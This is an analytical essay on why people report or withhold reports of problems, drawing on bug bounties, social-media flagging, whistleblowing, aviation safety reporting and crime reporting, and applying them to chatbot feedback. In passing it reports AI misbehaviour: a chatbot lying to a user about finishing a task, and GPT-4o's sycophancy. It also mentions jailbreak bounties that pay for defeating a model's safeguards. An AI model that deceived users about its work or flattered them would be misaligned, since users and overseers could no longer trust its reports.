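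A researcher who fears replacement has little reason to care whether AI agents are trained on their report or just given the technique to use. Suppose they discover a new way to get past a login page and earn one bounty for it. If an expert adds the technique to a checklist and AI agents then try it on a thousand other websites, the researcher has lost a thousand chances to use it. According to The CyberSec Guru, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins has described a future in which researchers are paid for this wider use of their techniques, but the company has not introduced such a scheme.

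The promises are also worded narrowly enough that researchers could still be suspicious. Singh and Prins's promise covers confidential data, but many reports on HackerOne are public. Zheng and colleagues, who did not work for the company, trained a model on 7,953 of them. HackerOne also acknowledges it has long used other kinds of machine learning to find patterns in its data, such as for classifying vulnerabilities. It says it would train language models on confidential customer data only "with customer permission". Its customers are the companies that receive the reports, and it does not promise on that page to ask the researchers who wrote them.

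Under HackerOne's terms that took effect on May 11, researchers keep ownership of their submissions but give the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to use them for its business, including to develop its products. The license seems broad enough to allow AI training. The terms refer readers to HackerOne's online documentation for how it uses AI, so researchers have to rely mainly on promises that the company could rewrite.

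The CyberSec Guru found no evidence that HackerOne had secretly trained a general-purpose model on private reports. The suspicion that it did may therefore be false, but it could still deter people from reporting.

### Did researchers stop submitting?

No published data isolate the dispute's effect on submissions, but the overall figures show no collapse. According to The CyberSec Guru, HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier. *Ars Technica's Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop* reports that the valid share stayed at about 25%, which implies that valid reports rose from roughly 6,700 to 11,700 a month.

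A rise in submissions doesn't show that researchers were unmoved, because AI tools have made reports much easier to produce. If a fifth of HackerOne's researchers had quit in protest and the rest had each used AI to submit 2.2 times as many reports, total submissions would still have risen by 76% (0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76). New researchers joining could also hide a boycott.

Comparing HackerOne with its rivals, as the Unsplash study compared photographers inside and outside the release, would also be hard because Bugcrowd's reports more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and most of them were false. A better test would follow researchers who were active on several platforms before January 2026 and count their valid reports on each. HackerOne's share of those reports would fall if the researchers moved their work elsewhere, even if their total output rose.

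Researchers also had a financial reason to stay. Payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, Sprague said in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). But if submissions grew by 76% over the same period, the average payout per submission fell by about 28%. Sprague also expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. Researchers therefore have good reason to fear competition from AI, whether or not anyone trains AI on their reports.

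### The flood of AI-written reports

AI-written reports may discourage researchers more than the training dispute does, because they leave companies less time to answer anyone. The software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined (*Agents vs. agents*). HackerOne's backlog reached a record as submissions grew much faster than fixes. Slow responses were already bug hunters' biggest complaint.

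The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, suspended its paid bounty in January, and the software group Nextcloud suspended its own in April. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a program for open-source software. Privacy Guides could not tell whether the problem was too many bad reports or too many good ones (*HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). By then, reports to curl had improved. When asked what the project had changed, its creator Daniel Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

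Others raised their standards. GitHub now expects a working demonstration of the attack, gives merchandise instead of cash for minor findings, and has split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Requiring a demonstration makes sense for security flaws, but few ordinary chatbot users could provide one. Someone who gets a dangerous answer once may be unable to make the model repeat it.

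AI can help sort the reports, but not yet reliably. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge public HackerOne reports, it recognized 91% of the valid ones but only 28% of the invalid ones. Elastic's newer system costs about $2 per report and agrees with human decisions 85% of the time. The 85% figure is less impressive if only a quarter of reports are valid, because a system that rejected every report would be right about 75% of the time.

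Human reviewers have biases too. Zheng and colleagues found that when reports were nearly identical, those from people with better reputations tended to fare better. A first-time reporter would be at a disadvantage even with the same evidence.

### What AI developers pay for

Like OpenAI's bounties, those run by Anthropic and Google mostly exclude the misbehavior that ordinary users encounter.

Anthropic has used bounties to test its defenses against dangerous misuse. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000, through HackerOne, for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get Claude to answer a wide range of forbidden questions about weapons. The bounty did not cover cases where Claude lied to a user about finishing a task.

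Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $30,000 including bonuses. It pays for security flaws, such as an attack that makes Gemini act on someone's account without permission. Google excluded jailbreaks and alignment problems and asked people to report these through the feedback tools inside its products. It reasoned that fixing a model's behavior takes long-term work on many reports and requires details of the conversation, which the feedback tools can collect. This makes sense as engineering, but it sends unpaid users to tools that may collect 24 hours of their chats.

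Similarly, GitHub generally doesn't treat unexpected output from a language model as a security flaw if the user chose to give the model untrustworthy material.

Sprague told Zorz that the number of HackerOne bounty programs covering AI products had doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen 222%. But more programs of this kind would not have paid anyone for reporting GPT-4o's sycophancy.

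### Whether payment drives out goodwill

Paying users for reports would give them a return for their data, but it could also weaken their wish to help, an effect psychologists and economists call crowding out.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students 50 questions from an IQ test. All received a fee for taking part. Students who got no extra money answered about 28 questions correctly on average, while those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23. At one shekel per correct answer, the average was about 35. In a second experiment, pairs of teenagers collected donations for charity. Unpaid pairs collected more than those who received a sum equal to 1% or 10% of what they raised.

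Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found a similar effect in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008). They invited 262 people in Sweden to take a health examination that would qualify them as blood donors. Offering the equivalent of about $7 cut the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30%, but had no significant effect on men. The drop disappeared when people could give the money to charity.

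Under the decision rule, a small payment could backfire. In the earlier example, the expected value of a fix was 2, the satisfaction of speaking up was 1, and the effort of reporting was 1. A user with a *D* of 1.8 reports, because the benefits (2 + 1 = 3) exceed the effort plus *D* (1 + 1.8 = 2.8). If a payment worth 0.5 makes reporting feel like a badly paid job and removes the satisfaction, the benefits fall to 2.5 and the user stays silent. With a payment worth 2, the benefits would be 4 even without the satisfaction, and the user would report.

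These experiments don't show that payment generally reduces helping. The Swedish result depended on women in one small sample. In 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field evidence on rewards for blood donors and found that 18 of 19 types of reward had increased donations. Bounties also pay far more than a few cents, and they attract people who want the money. Altruism's low rank among bug hunters could therefore mean that payment weakened their goodwill, or that people who care more about pay are more likely to become bug hunters.

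Eight of the 24 bug bounty hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed had motives that mattered more to them than money, and one, who wanted to "make companies secure", reported bugs regardless of payment. But replacing cash with merchandise, as GitHub does for minor findings, may not appeal to many hunters, who ranked such rewards last among the benefits.

A developer that paid for thumbs-down clicks would also attract people who invent failures. AI can write a plausible complaint in seconds. A false claim that a chatbot gave harmful medical advice may be harder to disprove than a false security report, because the alleged harm would have occurred outside the conversation.

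### How paid experts differ from ordinary users

Bug hunters look for flaws on purpose, usually choose which company to help, and can read its terms before they begin. Most chatbot users come across a failure while doing something else. They have no bounty to offset resentment about how their data is used, so resentment that a hunter would tolerate could stop them from reporting.

Privacy risks also differ between researchers and ordinary users. A researcher can test a chatbot with a new account and an invented patient, but an ordinary user's report may contain their own diagnosis. Removing the diagnosis could also remove details the developer needs to understand the mistake.

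## Flags on social platforms: effort, futility and fear of exposure

Social platforms such as YouTube and Instagram have long asked users to report harmful posts without pay. Most users don't report most of the harmful posts they see. In surveys, they say that reporting is futile, that it takes effort or that they fear being identified, but the surveys that listed such reasons did not include concern about the company's use of data as a possible answer.

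### What happens after the click

A flag asks a platform to review a post or an account. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) describes the usual process, which starts when the user picks a category from a menu. That choice can determine how soon anyone looks at the report. YouTube, for example, reviewed flags for sexual content involving minors immediately, while a flag about drug abuse might wait. A reviewer, often working for a contractor, removes the post, leaves it up or passes a difficult case to the company's policy team.

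Crawford and Gillespie mainly criticize flags for letting users say very little. Vine, a short-video service, offered only a button. Other platforms had longer menus, but users still couldn't show how serious they thought the problem was, or say that a post was disturbing but should stay up. Users also rarely learned what the platform had decided, though Facebook had a page where they could follow their complaints. Almost a decade later, *Cleaning Up the Streets*, a study of people who flag posts, found that YouTube thanked users but told them nothing more, while Facebook let them track their reports, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

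Crawford and Gillespie point out that this vagueness can suit the platform, which can cite flags as the will of its users when it removes a post and dismiss them as unreliable when it leaves one up. Some flags really are unreliable. In 2007, a group of bloggers began "Operation Smackdown", a campaign to get YouTube to remove pro-Muslim videos by flagging them as promoting terrorism. They published instructions and announced which videos to target.

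The absence of a flag is just as hard to interpret. Someone who watches a video without flagging it may like it, may not know about the button or may think flagging is pointless. An AI developer that counts thumbs-down clicks likewise can't tell why other users didn't click.

### How few people flag what they see

The lowest figure comes from Arturo Bejar, an engineer who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) includes an e-mail he sent to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2021. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days, that 1% of them reported it, and that 2% of those who reported got the content taken down. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a bad experience, 5,100 would report it and about 100 would get the content removed.

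The 1% probably understates people's willingness to flag. Slides from Instagram (2024), which became public through a court case, describe a survey from the summer of 2021 that matches the 51% figure. Each respondent answered questions about five issues chosen at random from a list of 22. About half of these issues, such as too many ads or app crashes, are not problems with a particular post or account, so nobody could flag them.

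Users most often responded to a bad experience by blocking or muting the account, and next most often by closing Instagram. Either way, they can solve their immediate problem without telling the company what went wrong. Chatbot users can similarly rephrase the question or switch to another chatbot.

The low success rate doesn't necessarily mean that nobody read the reports. Bejar (2023) states in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that when he worked at Facebook, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break the company's rules. These people may have had good reason to be upset, but a system designed to enforce rules could do little for them.

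Surveys that ask only about harmful content produce higher figures. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found in *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023) that about two in ten users had reported the last potentially harmful item they came across. Among children the figure was 12% in late 2025, although 87% knew about the reporting tools and 86% said they were easy to use (Ofcom, *Children's Online Experiences*, 2026). Not knowing how to report therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle here than it was for the ChatGPT users surveyed in 2023.

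Internet Matters' *Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025) found that 709 of 1,000 UK children aged 9 to 17 had experienced harm online, and that 36% of those 709 had reported it to the platform at some point. The 36% is the share of children who had ever reported, so it includes any child who saw a hundred hateful posts and flagged only one, a reporting rate of 1%.

### The reasons people give

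Internet Matters also asked all 1,000 children how far they agreed with statements about reporting. In a separate survey, Ofcom asked young people why they hadn't reported harmful content, and Research Live's *One in six young people flag harmful content online* gives some of the results.

| Barrier | Children who agreed (Internet Matters) | Young people who gave this reason (Research Live) |
|---|---|---|
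| Futility | About 40%: platforms don't respond or take too long | 21%: it won't make a difference |
| Effort | 35%: too many steps | No figure |
| Fear of being identified | At least 35%: scared of not staying anonymous | No figure |
| Not knowing how | 31%: don't understand the categories | 12%: don't know what to do or whom to tell |
| Concern about data use | Not asked | No figure |

Futility ranks first, effort and fear of being identified are probably close behind, and not knowing how to report is last. The ranking is rough, because a child can agree that reporting takes too many steps even if that isn't what stopped them. It also leaves out the most common reason in the Ofcom survey, seeing no need to do anything (29%).

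People who expect nothing to happen are often right. In the UK, new child safety duties for platforms took effect in July 2025. The Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds* (2026) found that the share of children who reported something and heard that the platform would look into it then rose from 13% to 27%. But the share who said the content had been taken down fell from 41% to 27%, and the proportion of children who reported harmful content hardly changed. Four months is a short time for habits to change, but more frequent acknowledgments alone don't seem to have persuaded more children to report.

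Users who fear being identified mostly fear the person they are reporting. A 15-year-old in Internet Matters' research gave the example of someone from school finding out. The survey figures fit this, with 55% of children bullied online by strangers having reported it, compared with 31% of those bullied by people they knew. Children may also prefer to settle things with a classmate in person or tell a teacher. Someone who reports a chatbot has no classmate to fear, so this barrier should matter less for AI, although users may still worry about the developer's staff reading their conversation.

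The Internet Matters survey gave children no way to say that they didn't report something because they resented what TikTok does with their data. Concern about data use therefore can't be ranked against their other reasons for not reporting.

Instagram asked whether people had ever had "concerns about the way Instagram might use" their data, as one of 22 bad experiences. Because the company chose each person's five issues at random, some people answered both this question and follow-up questions about what they had done after, say, being bullied. Instagram could have checked whether those who worried about their data responded differently, but its planned analyses do not include that comparison.

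### Moving the button

What people say about reporting turns out to be a poor guide to whether they do it. For Ofcom, Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Ofcom online trials*, ran an experiment with 2,400 UK adults who used video-sharing sites. Participants browsed six clips on a mock-up site. Three were harmless, and the others showed vaccine misinformation, a racist incident on the London Underground and a homophobic speech. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four designs:

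| Design | Share who reported at least one harmful clip |
|---|---|
| Report option hidden in a menu | 2% |
| Visible flag beside the like and share buttons | 6% |
| Visible flag, plus a prompt after a dislike or comment | 22% |
| Flag and prompt, plus a shorter list of simpler categories | 21% |

Simpler categories didn't produce more reports, but they made reports more accurate. The researchers later asked everyone to report a video of children fighting. Their estimates imply that about 12% of people with the hidden option reported it under a correct category, compared with about 48% of those with the simpler list.

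Most participants agreed at least slightly that reporting makes a difference, and most said they would report harmful videos in future. Yet 98% of those with the hidden reporting option reported nothing. A sense of futility therefore doesn't explain this well, and neither does perceived exploitation, because the site was a mock-up and the clips were not about the participants. Many people apparently report only if something reminds them at the right moment.

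This supports the suspicion that data use rarely comes to mind when someone decides whether to click. If resentment cut reporting by 40%, as it may have cut uploads by Unsplash's photographers, the 22% reporting rate would fall to about 13%. That would be a large loss, but the remaining rate would still be more than six times the rate with the hidden option.

A prompt would probably increase reporting less on a real platform than it did in the experiment. Ofcom warns that participants may have reported more because they knew they were in a study, and that a prompt may lose its effect once users have seen it many times.

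Reporting can feel easier even when it takes more steps. When Facebook first gave 13- and 14-year-olds questions to help them deal with bullying and harassment, 11% completed them. Bejar's team rewrote the questions with teenagers, asking what was happening and how they felt, and used the answers to offer specific help. The new version had more steps and covered more kinds of problems, but 82% completed it. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the figures cover only teenagers who had already asked for help. Still, people seem willing to answer more questions if the options fit their problem and they get something useful in return. A thumbs-down button takes less effort, but it doesn't offer options that fit the user's problem or anything useful in return.

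### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give people an easy way to report illegal content. If the reporter leaves contact details, the platform must confirm that it received the report, then tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. These rules address effort and futility, but they can't fully remove the fear of being identified, because platforms can't reply to people who report anonymously.

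In October 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had breached the duty to make reporting simple (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). The law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* lists the alleged faults as unnecessary steps, extra demands on users and deceptive design. The Commission thought these could confuse people and put them off reporting. If the Commission is right, some of the failure to report that surveys attribute to users' attitudes results from the platforms' choices.

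Platforms have a reason to prefer fewer reports, because each one brings work and legal risk. PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act transparency* explains that a platform can lose its protection from liability under the Act if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. AI developers have more mixed incentives, because a thumbs-down is also useful training data. They may want many quick ratings but be less keen on detailed complaints about harm.

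The reporting duty was written for illegal content that people store or share on a service. It offers little to a chatbot user who complains that the model lied about finishing a task, since that usually isn't illegal.

### From flags to AI reports

Distrust over data evidently doesn't stop all flagging. Worry about data use was common enough for Instagram to include it among its 22 top issues, yet at the rates in Bejar's e-mail, a service with a billion users would receive reports from about 5 million people a week. This is evidence against perceived exploitation making most users refuse to report.

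But we can't tell from a large number of flags how many more there would be if users trusted the company. Suppose distrust stopped one in five people who would otherwise have reported from doing so. Without that distrust, 1.25% of Instagram users with a bad experience would have reported it instead of 1%. Nobody could detect that loss from the total, especially when moving a button can triple the number of people who report.

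Flagging also usually involves less privacy loss than reporting an AI, because the flagged post is someone else's and the platform already displays it, while a user who reports a chatbot's answer hands over their own conversation. In the decision rule, the perceived loss *D* is therefore close to zero for most flags, and the low figures show that people seldom report even then. Resentment about data would reduce AI reports from a level that may already be very low.

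Reports of private messages are a closer comparison, since they can expose part of the reporter's own conversation. Of the Instagram users who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% had received them in private messages or chats. In the Internet Matters survey, children were most likely to have reported sexual abuse or harassment by other children, at 59%, compared with 23% for false or misleading information. Some of those reports probably involved embarrassing messages, which suggests that people will give up privacy when the harm is serious enough. But reporting a chatbot conversation about an illness mainly exposes the reporter, whereas such messages mainly incriminate the sender.

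## Whistleblowing, safety reports and crime reports: what happens when reports can be turned against the reporter

People who report fraud at work, a mistake in the cockpit or a crime to the police risk having the report used against them. Most ChatGPT users who click thumbs-down don't face this risk. But researchers have studied these other reporters for decades, and some of the studies show what happened when the rules on how reports could be used changed.

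### What whistleblowers say and what they do

A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who discloses its wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower laws, including California's SB 53 for large AI developers, mainly protect employees, not customers.

Real whistleblowers are hard to find, so many researchers ask people what they would do in a hypothetical situation. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people to compare these stated intentions with actual reporting. Personal characteristics, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report than to whether they had reported. A factor that changes questionnaire answers may therefore have much less effect on real reporting.

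The intentions and actions came from different studies, however, so differences in method could explain some of the gap. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) covers both in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company said whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated their likelihood of reporting it from 1 to 5. About 42% of the 233 people who had faced the decision reported, which gives an average of 2.70 if a report counts as 5 and silence as 1. The 935 who only imagined it averaged 3.35.

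Oelrich also asked how much people feared, or would fear, trouble at work, a poor investigation and a leak of their identity. Each extra point on this five-point fear scale went with a 0.32-point drop in real reporting (equivalent to 8 percentage points), but only a 0.08-point drop in imagined reporting. Oelrich concludes that people underestimate how much fear will affect them. This fits the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behavior, in which intentions and actions differ when people misjudge how hard acting will be.

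The gap is less certain than it looks. A real decision has to be scored as 1 or 5, which exaggerates differences between people. When Oelrich compared real decisions only with imagined answers at those two extremes, the difference was not statistically significant. People who had kept silent may also have remembered more fear than they felt at the time. The scale also mixes fear of punishment with a sense of futility, since people who expect a poor investigation don't expect reporting to achieve much.

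There is no simple way to correct a survey of intentions, because the meta-analysis suggests that surveys exaggerate most influences, while Oelrich's results suggest that they understate fear. ChatGPT users who rated hypothetical data terms reacted only slightly to whether their name was attached, but a user with something to hide might react much more strongly to a real reporting form.

Formal protections don't necessarily reassure people. In Oelrich's survey, employees reported more if their company had measures such as a code of conduct, compliance training and a compliance officer, but they were no less afraid.

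Large rewards may outweigh fear. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain some of the gap. The rewards can also run to millions of dollars, far more than anyone would pay a user for a thumbs-down rating.

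Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports that employees had made through internal hotlines. Companies with one standard deviation more reports, a typical difference between companies, later had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. In *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch conclude that more reports don't necessarily mean more problems. Their findings in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines a clear return on investment* also show that companies with weaker internal controls and signs of manipulated earnings used their hotlines less. Good management could explain both the higher number of reports and the lower number of lawsuits, so the study doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. But an AI developer that gets few complaints can't assume that its model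 is behaving well.

### How US aviation protects people who report mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*.

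The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and punishes violations, set up a reporting program in spring 1975. The agency promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and offered a limited waiver of penalties. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, says the program had received no reports after six months. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) calls the earlier flow of information "light", so zero may be an exaggeration, but both accounts agree that the program failed.

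Pilots distrusted the FAA because it could punish them and because it had a bad record with their data. Eisenbraun describes an earlier study of near-collisions whose participants believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the information they supplied. This is close to perceived data exploitation, except that the participants objected to how the agency handled the data, not to it making a profit.

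In April 1976, NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over the collection of reports. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, describe how it handles them:

1. The reporter sends NASA a description of the event, with their name and contact details on a separate identification strip.
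2. Staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it to the authorities with the name attached, because the protections don't cover such reports.
3. Expert analysts read the other reports and may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
4. NASA puts a date stamp on the identification strip and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
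5. Staff delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and only then add the report to the database. The airport, for example, may become "ZZZ".

The reporter also has two kinds of legal protection. One is what Reynard, who directed the system, calls "use immunity". Suppose a pilot accidentally leaves an assigned altitude and an air traffic controller tells the FAA. The FAA can open a case using the controller's account, but a federal regulation forbids it to use the pilot's report or anything learned from that report. This is a strict form of purpose limitation, the rule that data given for one purpose may not be used for another.

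The second protection is a waiver of penalties. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their license if they sent NASA a report within 10 days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years.

Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably start without the waiver but considered use immunity essential. In 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the waiver. The FAA had completed 324 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the waiver had blocked another 116. Pilots and controllers protested. Eisenbraun describes a compromise that kept the waiver for whoever filed the report and removed it for everyone else involved in the incident.

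Reports to NASA continued to grow, from an average of 8,841 a month in 2023 to about 11,000 in the first part of 2025, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). This growth doesn't show whether the waiver is necessary, because the waiver still exists in a narrower form. Online forms have also made reporting easier, and airlines can forward copies of their internal reports. But about 42% of reports have nothing to do with violations, according to AOPA, so many people report without needing the waiver.

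The contrast between the FAA's program and NASA's suggests that a promise not to misuse reports may not be enough if the recipient has the power to break it. But in 1976 the FAA also won the support of pilots' and controllers' organisations, most of which had opposed the first program, and agreed to keep the names of airlines out of the database. NASA also showed people that their reports were useful by sending a letter of thanks and a safety bulletin with their receipt. Reynard warned that most reporters would stop reporting if they saw no results.

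Aviation companies still worry about where safety information may end up. The FAA feared they would withhold information from a separate safety partnership if the public could request it, so in October 2026 it exempted much of that information from public-records requests, according to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026).

### What changed in Denmark in 2001

Safety writers often cite Denmark as proof that legal protection produces more reports. They usually say that air traffic controllers there filed about 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law protected them from punishment, and 980 in the year after.

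The best source for these numbers is a case study by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, in *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). It also found that reports of two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so reporting of this kind of incident roughly tripled. Most of the other 930 or so reports concerned kinds of events that the figure of 15 did not cover.

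Even the tripling doesn't isolate the effect of protection, because the law also made reporting compulsory and allowed penalties for controllers who failed to report. It guaranteed confidentiality, penalized anyone who breached it, and exempted the reports from public-records requests. Naviair wrote to every controller about the new system, assigned staff to investigate the reports and regularly told controllers what it had learned. The Danish case shows that these measures worked in combination, but the threat of a penalty for not reporting doesn't apply to AI users, because giving a thumbs-down is voluntary.

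### Emergency calls in Milwaukee

Crime reporting is a closer match in one respect, because victims and witnesses are ordinary members of the public. In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee severely beat Frank Jude. The local newspaper reported it the following February.

In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (2016), Matthew Desmond, Andrew Papachristos and David Kirk modeled weekly emergency calls in the city's neighborhoods before and after the story, controlling for crime and earlier calling patterns. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls over roughly a year than they otherwise would have, and that more than half of the drop was in Black neighborhoods.

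In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?* (2020), Michael Zoorob reanalyzed the data and found that the result depended on an outlier in the final week, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same models showed no statistically significant drop. Zoorob also compared calls shortly before and after publication and found no decline in Black neighborhoods, white neighborhoods or the city as a whole.

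Desmond and colleagues defended their conclusion in a reply in the same journal. But if the newspaper story had made people stop calling, the drop should have shown up soon after the story ran. Trust may have declined more slowly, though that would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other changes in Milwaukee that year. The 22,200 figure is therefore too uncertain to support a claim about reporting in general.

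A later study, *Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement* (2021), better separates reporting from crime. Desmond Ang and colleagues compared emergency calls with the number of gunshots that microphones detected in eight US cities. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, calls fell sharply relative to gunshots, in both white and non-white neighborhoods, and stayed lower for months. The ratio of calls to gunshots is close to a true reporting rate, but gunshots also surged that summer, and people who hear shots often may stop calling about each one even if they trust the police as much as before.

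Neither study concerns data reuse. Callers may have feared that the police would hurt someone, or may no longer have wanted to cooperate with them. To test the effect of data reuse, we need to look at cases where the police share information with immigration authorities.

### Immigration enforcement and crime victims

When local police in the US arrest someone, they send the person's fingerprints to the FBI to check for a criminal record. Secure Communities, a program the federal government introduced county by county from 2008 to 2013, also used these fingerprints for immigration enforcement. The FBI passed them on to the immigration authorities, who could then seek to deport the person.

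*Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety* (2024), by Felipe Gonçalves, Elisa Jácome and Emily Weisburst, compared places that already had the program with places that didn't yet, using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. The program reduced the share of Hispanic victims who reported crimes by about 30%, and Hispanic residents became about 16% more likely to be victims.

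Secure Communities covered people the police had arrested, not people who called for help. Victims may have feared that the police would ask about their immigration status or arrest a relative, or they may have misunderstood the program.

The effect probably also reached people who could not be deported. Suppose a quarter of Hispanic victims were in the country illegally and normally reported as often as everyone else. Even if all of them had stopped reporting, the overall rate would have fallen by only 25%, so a 30% drop would mean that some citizens and legal residents had stopped too. *Insecure Communities* (Nik Theodore, 2013) describes a telephone survey in which 44% of Latinos said they would be less likely to contact the police after a crime for fear of questions about immigration status, as did 28% of those born in the US. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that people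 were also worried about family and friends.

Two other studies examined what happened when the threat receded. In 2015, the government replaced Secure Communities with a program that focused on people convicted of serious crimes. *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting* (Jácome, 2022) examines this change using Dallas police records that include the complainant's ethnicity. Reports of violent and property crime by Hispanic residents increased by at most about a tenth. The records don't include crimes that nobody reported, so part of the increase could reflect more crime against Hispanic residents.

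*Silence of the Innocents* (2020), by Stefano Comino, Giovanni Mastrobuoni and Antonio Nicolò, studies a larger change, the 1986 law that gave legal status to millions of immigrants. After the law, Hispanic crime victims in cities with many undocumented immigrants became much more likely to go to the police, while other victims' behavior did not change. The researchers estimate that undocumented victims had reported about 11% of crimes and that gaining legal status tripled this rate. The survey didn't record legal status, so the estimate depends on assumptions about who was undocumented. Legal status may also have made people more confident or settled, but reduced fear of deportation is the most obvious explanation for such a large change.

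The size of the effect is uncertain, and studies of police records can miss it. Thomas Miles and Adam Cox found in *Does Immigration Enforcement Reduce Crime?* (2014) that Secure Communities had no observable effect on recorded crime rates. Gonçalves and colleagues also found no change in total reported crimes, but their survey showed that Hispanic residents suffered more crimes and reported fewer of them.

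For example, suppose Hispanic residents suffer 100 crimes and report 40 of them. If crimes rise by 16% and the reporting rate falls by 30%, from 40% to 28%, they suffer 116 crimes and report about 32. In a city where other residents report another 400, total reports fall by less than 2%, which is easy to miss. Similarly, an AI developer could see a steady number of thumbs-down clicks while one group of users stopped reporting.

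### Harm to the reporter and profit for the recipient

The evidence suggests that reuse of a report deters people more when it can hurt them than when it only benefits the recipient, although no study has tested both on the same people. OpenAI may make money by training on a bad answer without further harming the user, whereas a crime victim could be deported if their details are sent to immigration officers.

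The percentages alone don't show this. Photographers whose pictures Unsplash released for AI training cut their uploads by about 40%, more than the 30% drop in reporting among Hispanic crime victims. But the photographers had been giving their pictures away and lost little by stopping, while crime victims who didn't report gave up a chance of police protection. The 30% is also an average that includes many people who were in no danger of deportation.

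In the decision rule, resentment about profit raises the perceived loss *D*, while possible punishment raises the risk *R*. For the earlier user who values a fix at 200, the benefits of reporting come to 21 and the effort is 1, so they still report when *D* is 3. But if they also see a 1% chance of losing their job over the report, a loss they value at 5,000, *R* is 50 and they stay silent, even though the failure matters a great deal to them.

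The aviation system also supports the distinction. Pilots sent NASA reports once they trusted that nobody would use them for punishment, even though NASA openly wanted the reports for its own research. But NASA published what it learned and didn't sell it, so pilots might have been less willing to report to a company. In the vignette studies of chatbot users, which are closer to the AI case, people cared whether the recipient could identify them but hardly distinguished between a big tech company and a charity.

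A stronger deterrent doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of reports more, because it may affect far fewer users. If people who fear harm would normally send 2% of all reports and two-thirds of them stay silent, the developer loses about 1.3% of its reports. If people who merely resent the company's profit would normally send 30% and a tenth of them stay silent, it loses 3%. But the reports lost to fear would be concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, and the developer might receive almost no reports about those.

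### AI users whom a report could hurt

Reporting a conversation can put the user at more risk even though the developer already has it. For Claude users who have opted out of training, a report extends how long the conversation is stored, which gives a court or a hacker about 60 times as long to obtain it. A report also singles out one conversation among billions, and an employee may then see it.

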